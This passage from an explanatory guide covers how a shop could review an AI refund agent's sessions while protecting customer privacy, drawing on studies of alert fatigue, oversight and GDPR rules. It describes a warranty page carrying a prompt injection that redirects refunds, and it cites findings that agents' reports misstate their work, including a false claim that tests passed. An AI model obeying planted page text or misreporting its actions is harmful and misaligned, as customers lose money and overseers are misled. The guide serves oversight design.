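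Too many questions also make people careless. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that constant requests for approval can lead people to consent out of habit, without much thought, and recommends placing checks before actions that are hard to reverse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that reviewers have limited attention, so excessive escalation can reduce safety. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. If the shop asked customers about all 4,000 refunds, they would soon tap "yes" without reading. Asking only when a refund didn't go to the original card would mean questioning about 40 customers on a normal day.

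There is some evidence that preventing bad actions works better than expecting people to catch them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four oversight methods. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based methods were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with a comparable improvement in people's ability to intervene once such an action was visible.

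### Four disclosures, each with a reason

If someone has to examine a session, the shop can disclose it in four steps. The reviewer needs a new reason for each step and stops as soon as the case is clear.

| Step | What the reviewer sees | Reason | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | Score and the fields that caused the alert | The alert is in the queue | Nobody; any trained reviewer may look |
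| 2. Pseudonymised trace | Tool calls, typed fields and codes for people | The alert alone doesn't settle the case | The reviewer, who records the reason |
| 3. Relevant content | One message or tool response, with known names masked | The trace leaves a specific question open | A second reviewer |
| 4. Identity | One person's name and contact details | Somebody has to repay, warn or question that person | The review manager and a manager from another team |

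At step 3, the second reviewer sees the request but not the content. "I need the tool response that contained the account number" is a good request, while "I want to see what happened" is too broad.

Two managers have to approve step 4 because it links everything the reviewer has read to a real person. The AEPD suggests considering such double checks, known as the "four eyes" principle, for automated processes that greatly affect people's rights. The second manager shouldn't be the shop's data protection officer, who would then have to audit their own approvals. If a delay could put somebody in danger, one manager should be able to approve the step alone, and a second should check the decision within a day.

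The reviewer rarely needs to know the person's identity. The service that holds the pseudonym key can send Ruth's name directly to the clerk who will contact her. Hiding names can also make the review fairer. The AEPD recommends anonymising some information for people who make decisions about others, to avoid bias. A reviewer who sees only the pseudonym C-41 can't be influenced by a foreign surname or a wealthy postcode.

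In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues used a similar arrangement when studying security alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The whole research team could use hashed network addresses. Only members who worked closely with the centre's security staff could see addresses with the last part removed, and only for case studies.

### One refund, reviewed twice

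Suppose the agent sends Ruth's €64 to a bank account, and the detector flags the session a few minutes later. The alert contains a high score and the field "original card: no". The transfer could be a theft or an ordinary bank refund, so the reviewer opens the pseudonymised trace.

In the first version, the trace shows that the order belongs to the customer who asked, that the refund equals the price, and that a refund to the card failed because the card had expired. The account number came from the customer's message. The reviewer closes the case at step 2 without seeing Ruth's name or anything she wrote.

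In the second version, the alert is the same, but the trace contains an additional call, in which the agent opened the lamp manufacturer's warranty page and got the account number. The reviewer asks for the text of that page, and a colleague approves. The page contains an instruction for agents to pay refunds for broken glass into a "claims account". This is a prompt injection, and the reviewer found the proof in text that contains no customer data. The shop blocks the page and searches the other traces for sessions that opened it.

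Ruth still hasn't received her money, although the agent e-mailed her to say it was on its way. Two managers therefore approve step 4, and a clerk learns her name, apologises and repeats the refund. The reviewer still knows her only as C-41. Nobody has to see Martin's details or find out that the refund ran under Tom's account.

Stopping early carries a risk, because a thief who had taken over Ruth's shop account and typed in his own bank details would leave a trace that looks just like the one in the first version. The shop could have a second reviewer continue to step 3 on one in twenty of the cases closed at step 2, and count how often the text changes the verdict.

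### Checking the reviewers

The shop should log every disclosure with the reviewer, the time, the session, the step, the reason and any approver. Reviewers must not be able to edit this log. Someone outside the review team, such as the data protection officer, should check it every month for patterns such as these:

- a reviewer opened text without an alert, a complaint or a place in an approved sample
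- the customer has the same surname or street as the reviewer
- two colleagues approve each other's requests within seconds
- somebody opened a decoy, an invented session under a celebrity's name that has no alert

Reviewers' written reasons need checking too. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study of 12 full-time analysts in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's computers for attacks. The analysts reviewed six cases from their own workplace. They correctly distinguished real problems from false alarms in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

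This was a small study at one centre, and explaining a verdict is different from justifying access. Still, it suggests that a free-text box will collect many plausible but wrong reasons. The shop could have reviewers select the field they can't explain, such as "source of account number", and add a sentence. An auditor can then compare the reason with the trace.

The access log is also personal data about the reviewers. If managers used it to rank reviewers by speed, they would have a reason to close cases without thinking.

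### How well people judge alerts

Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the supercomputing centre's monitoring tool produced from 2018 to 2022. The tool produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine. Even the lower figure would be more than 2,600 per person, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to successful attacks.

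About 49% were benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected what it was meant to detect but there was a legitimate explanation. At least another 27% came from failed attacks. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners, who also attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. These alerts are harder to eliminate than technical errors because something unusual did happen. In the shop's case, a customer's expired card might trigger one, but if the trace records the failed card payment, a reviewer can close the alert without reading any text.

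The shop's reviewers have a much easier job, with only 50 alerts a day, and are more likely to suffer from monotony than from overload. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, defines alert fatigue by the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false-positive rate and the decline in decision quality. The shop can easily count alerts without a decision. To measure quality, it can add invented faults to the queue and compare how many of them reviewers recognise at the beginning and end of a shift.

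### How well people judge agent traces

Reviewers also make mistakes when they have plenty of time and information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the children's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

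In the second study, participants judged completed tasks using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result too readily.

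The third study compared an ordinary trace with a new display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the evidence. Participants took almost four minutes per task with either version. Their accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display, a difference of two answers out of 48. The published figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but their confidence in those mistaken judgements was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 for the ordinary trace.

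These participants judged answers to research questions, not suspicious payments, so the shop's reviewers may miss more or less than 46% of faults. But the results give little support to the idea that showing people more of a trace makes them much more accurate. A short list of requirements, such as "refund equals price" and "customer supplied the account number", seems a good starting point for step 2. The display should distinguish "no" from "unknown" and shouldn't show a green tick merely because the agent claimed a requirement was met.

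An agent's own summary of its work is an even poorer basis for review. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what they had done. The reports mentioned only about 9% of the actions, and even that may be too high because the model that matched reports to actions was lenient. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had never run a test. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log. Giving reviewers a short summary instead of the trace to protect privacy can therefore hide the step they need to see.

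People can also supervise agents before anything goes wrong. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. If the shop sets a refund limit or a list of permitted payment destinations, people have fewer sessions to read afterwards.

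### Sampling sessions that raised no alert

Reviewers who see only alerts won't see the bad sessions that a detector misses. The supercomputing centre's network alerts missed four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues investigated. To estimate how many faults its own detector misses, the shop has to examine some sessions that the detector didn't flag.

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find no fault. If a share $p$ of all unflagged sessions were bad, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

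$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of its unflagged sessions are bad. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

The 1% is a share of the 9,950 unflagged sessions, not of all faults, so it amounts to about 100 sessions a day. If the detector catches seven bad sessions a day, the sample is compatible with a recall of anywhere from about 7% to 100%. If the detector misses three a day, a sample of 300 has only a 9% chance of including any of them.

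The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they recognised only 13 out of 24, as in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the upper bound would be about 1.8% instead of 1%.

A sample of 300 is much better at revealing large failures. If an update damaged 2% of sessions without causing alerts, the sample would almost certainly include at least one damaged session. The sample is also more informative if the shop draws it from a risky group. Suppose 200 sessions a day send personal data to a new address. If reviewers read 300 such sessions over a month and find no fault, the upper bound is two missed cases a day in that group.

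The privacy objection is serious because 300 sessions contain the records of about 600 people, and the shop has no reason to suspect that anything went wrong in their sessions. Martin could reasonably ask why a stranger should read about his father-and-daughter lamp delivery to test a piece of software. But without any sample, the shop could disclose addresses for months without noticing. That risk justifies a small sample, but not a permanent one of 300 sessions a day.

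Software should choose the sessions so that reviewers can't pick people they know. Reviewers should see masked text and go on to step 4 only if they find a fault. The shop can test with invented customers first, then use real sessions to look for faults that its tests didn't cover. It should stop sampling a group once new results no longer change what the shop does.

### Limits on what reviewers may do with a case

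The ban on using traces for performance reviews must also cover the reviewers' notes. If a fault occurred under Tom's account, the report should leave out his name and go to the team that maintains the agent. The shop should decide in advance what happens if a trace suggests that Tom is stealing. It could identify him only if two managers approve, inform the works council if there is one, and let him explain before it draws any conclusion.

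Health details and similar data need stricter treatment at every step. The AEPD suggests that software could use sensitive data without exposing them to human operators. The shop's software could replace a sentence about Martin's illness with "health detail hidden" and reveal the sentence only if the fault concerns it. If a reviewer sees such a detail by accident, the reviewer should record in the case notes that the agent disclosed a health detail, but not the detail itself.

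An outside contractor who reviews alerts should normally stop at step 2. The contract should limit the contractor to the shop's instructions, forbid downloads and the use of cases for training or other clients, and require approval for subcontractors. Remote access from outside the European Economic Area can count as an international transfer even if the data stay on a European server. Using pseudonyms doesn't remove these duties. In October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position on changes to the GDPR. Pseudonymised data would remain personal for a controller's processors, such as this contractor, under that position, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

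Reviewers shouldn't pass cases to the police themselves. The shop should name one person, preferably with legal training, to check that a request has a legal basis and covers only specific sessions. A second person should approve the disclosure unless someone's life is in danger. The shop should also tell the authorities which actions the agent took by itself, because a log that lists a refund under Tom's account could otherwise look like evidence against him.

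### Notice, access and objection

The shop's privacy notice should tell customers and staff that software checks sessions and that people may read some of them. The shop doesn't have to write to Ruth every time a reviewer opens a pseudonymised trace, but it should contact her if the review affects her, such as by delaying her refund.

If the agent sent Martin's address to a stranger and this is likely to put him at high risk, the shop has to tell him without undue delay. The Council's position would extend the deadline for telling the regulator from 72 to 96 hours and limit reporting to breaches that are likely to cause a high risk. The existing rules still apply, because negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports.

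Shi and DiFranzo argue that someone like Martin may need only a few facts: which action affected him, on what authority, who is responsible and how to have it corrected. A full trace would make it harder for him to see what happened and could reveal Ruth's data. The shop could send him a short message with a case number and a contact who can act on his reply.

Such arrangements seem rare in published designs. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. They found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, two clearly described ways to recover from a bad action, and only one clearly described a way for people to challenge such an action. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish.

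Ruth's right to a copy of her data also covers the alert and any notes about her. In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people may learn when and why an organisation consulted their data. They generally have no right to the names of employees who followed the employer's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights. The shop should therefore be able to export dates and reasons from its access log without reviewers' names.

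The customer must also be able to dispute the result of a review. If a reviewer has marked her refund as suspicious, a different person should consider her explanation and correct any error in the record. Otherwise, the mark could cause another alert the next time she contacts the shop.

### When an alert becomes an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. According to the AEPD, a similarly significant decision has the potential to do at least one of the following:

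- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent effect
- in the most extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them

Holding a €64 refund for half an hour almost certainly falls below this level. Automatically refusing a refund to which Ruth is legally entitled could have a legal effect, even though the amount is small. It is less clear whether permanently closing her account would reach this level. She can buy lamps elsewhere, but losing an account at a bank or the only pharmacy in the area would be much more serious. If an alert automatically suspended Tom without pay, Article 22 would very likely apply.

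An organisation may make such decisions automatically only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, people must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses health or other special-category data.

Adding a person who clicks "approve" isn't enough to avoid Article 22. The AEPD's criteria for effective supervision include the authority to change the result, suitable training, independence, and enough information and time for each decision. A reviewer who sees only the score and has thirty seconds per case meets few of them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily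 on it when deciding about a contract. If the shop's reviewers confirm almost every block, the detector may in effect be making the decision.

The shop can largely avoid the problem by letting software pause an action but not refuse it. The pause could expire after four hours unless a reviewer extends it and gives a reason. Small refunds would then go ahead, since paying €64 by mistake is usually less harmful than leaving a customer without an answer. An e-mail that would send somebody's address to a stranger should stay blocked, and a clerk should contact the customer.

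### Delaying notice for security

The shop can delay notifying a suspected attacker and leave exact thresholds out of its explanations. If a thief controls Ruth's account, a message about the investigation could prompt him to delete evidence or move the money. A detailed explanation could also help him avoid the next alert.

This argument doesn't justify keeping Martin uninformed. If a stranger has his address, he may need to protect himself immediately, and the shop can warn him without explaining how it discovered the leak. If the thief can read Ruth's e-mail, the shop should phone her instead of waiting. The argument also doesn't justify hiding the general fact that the shop monitors sessions.

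A delay needs a written reason, an approver and an end date. "Until the investigation is over" is too vague an end date, since investigations at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average after an attack. The shop could allow seven days and require a new approval for each extension. If Ruth asks for her data in the meantime, the GDPR normally gives the shop one month to answer, or up to three for a complex request. The shop can't refuse just because the case is still open, unless another legal exception allows it.
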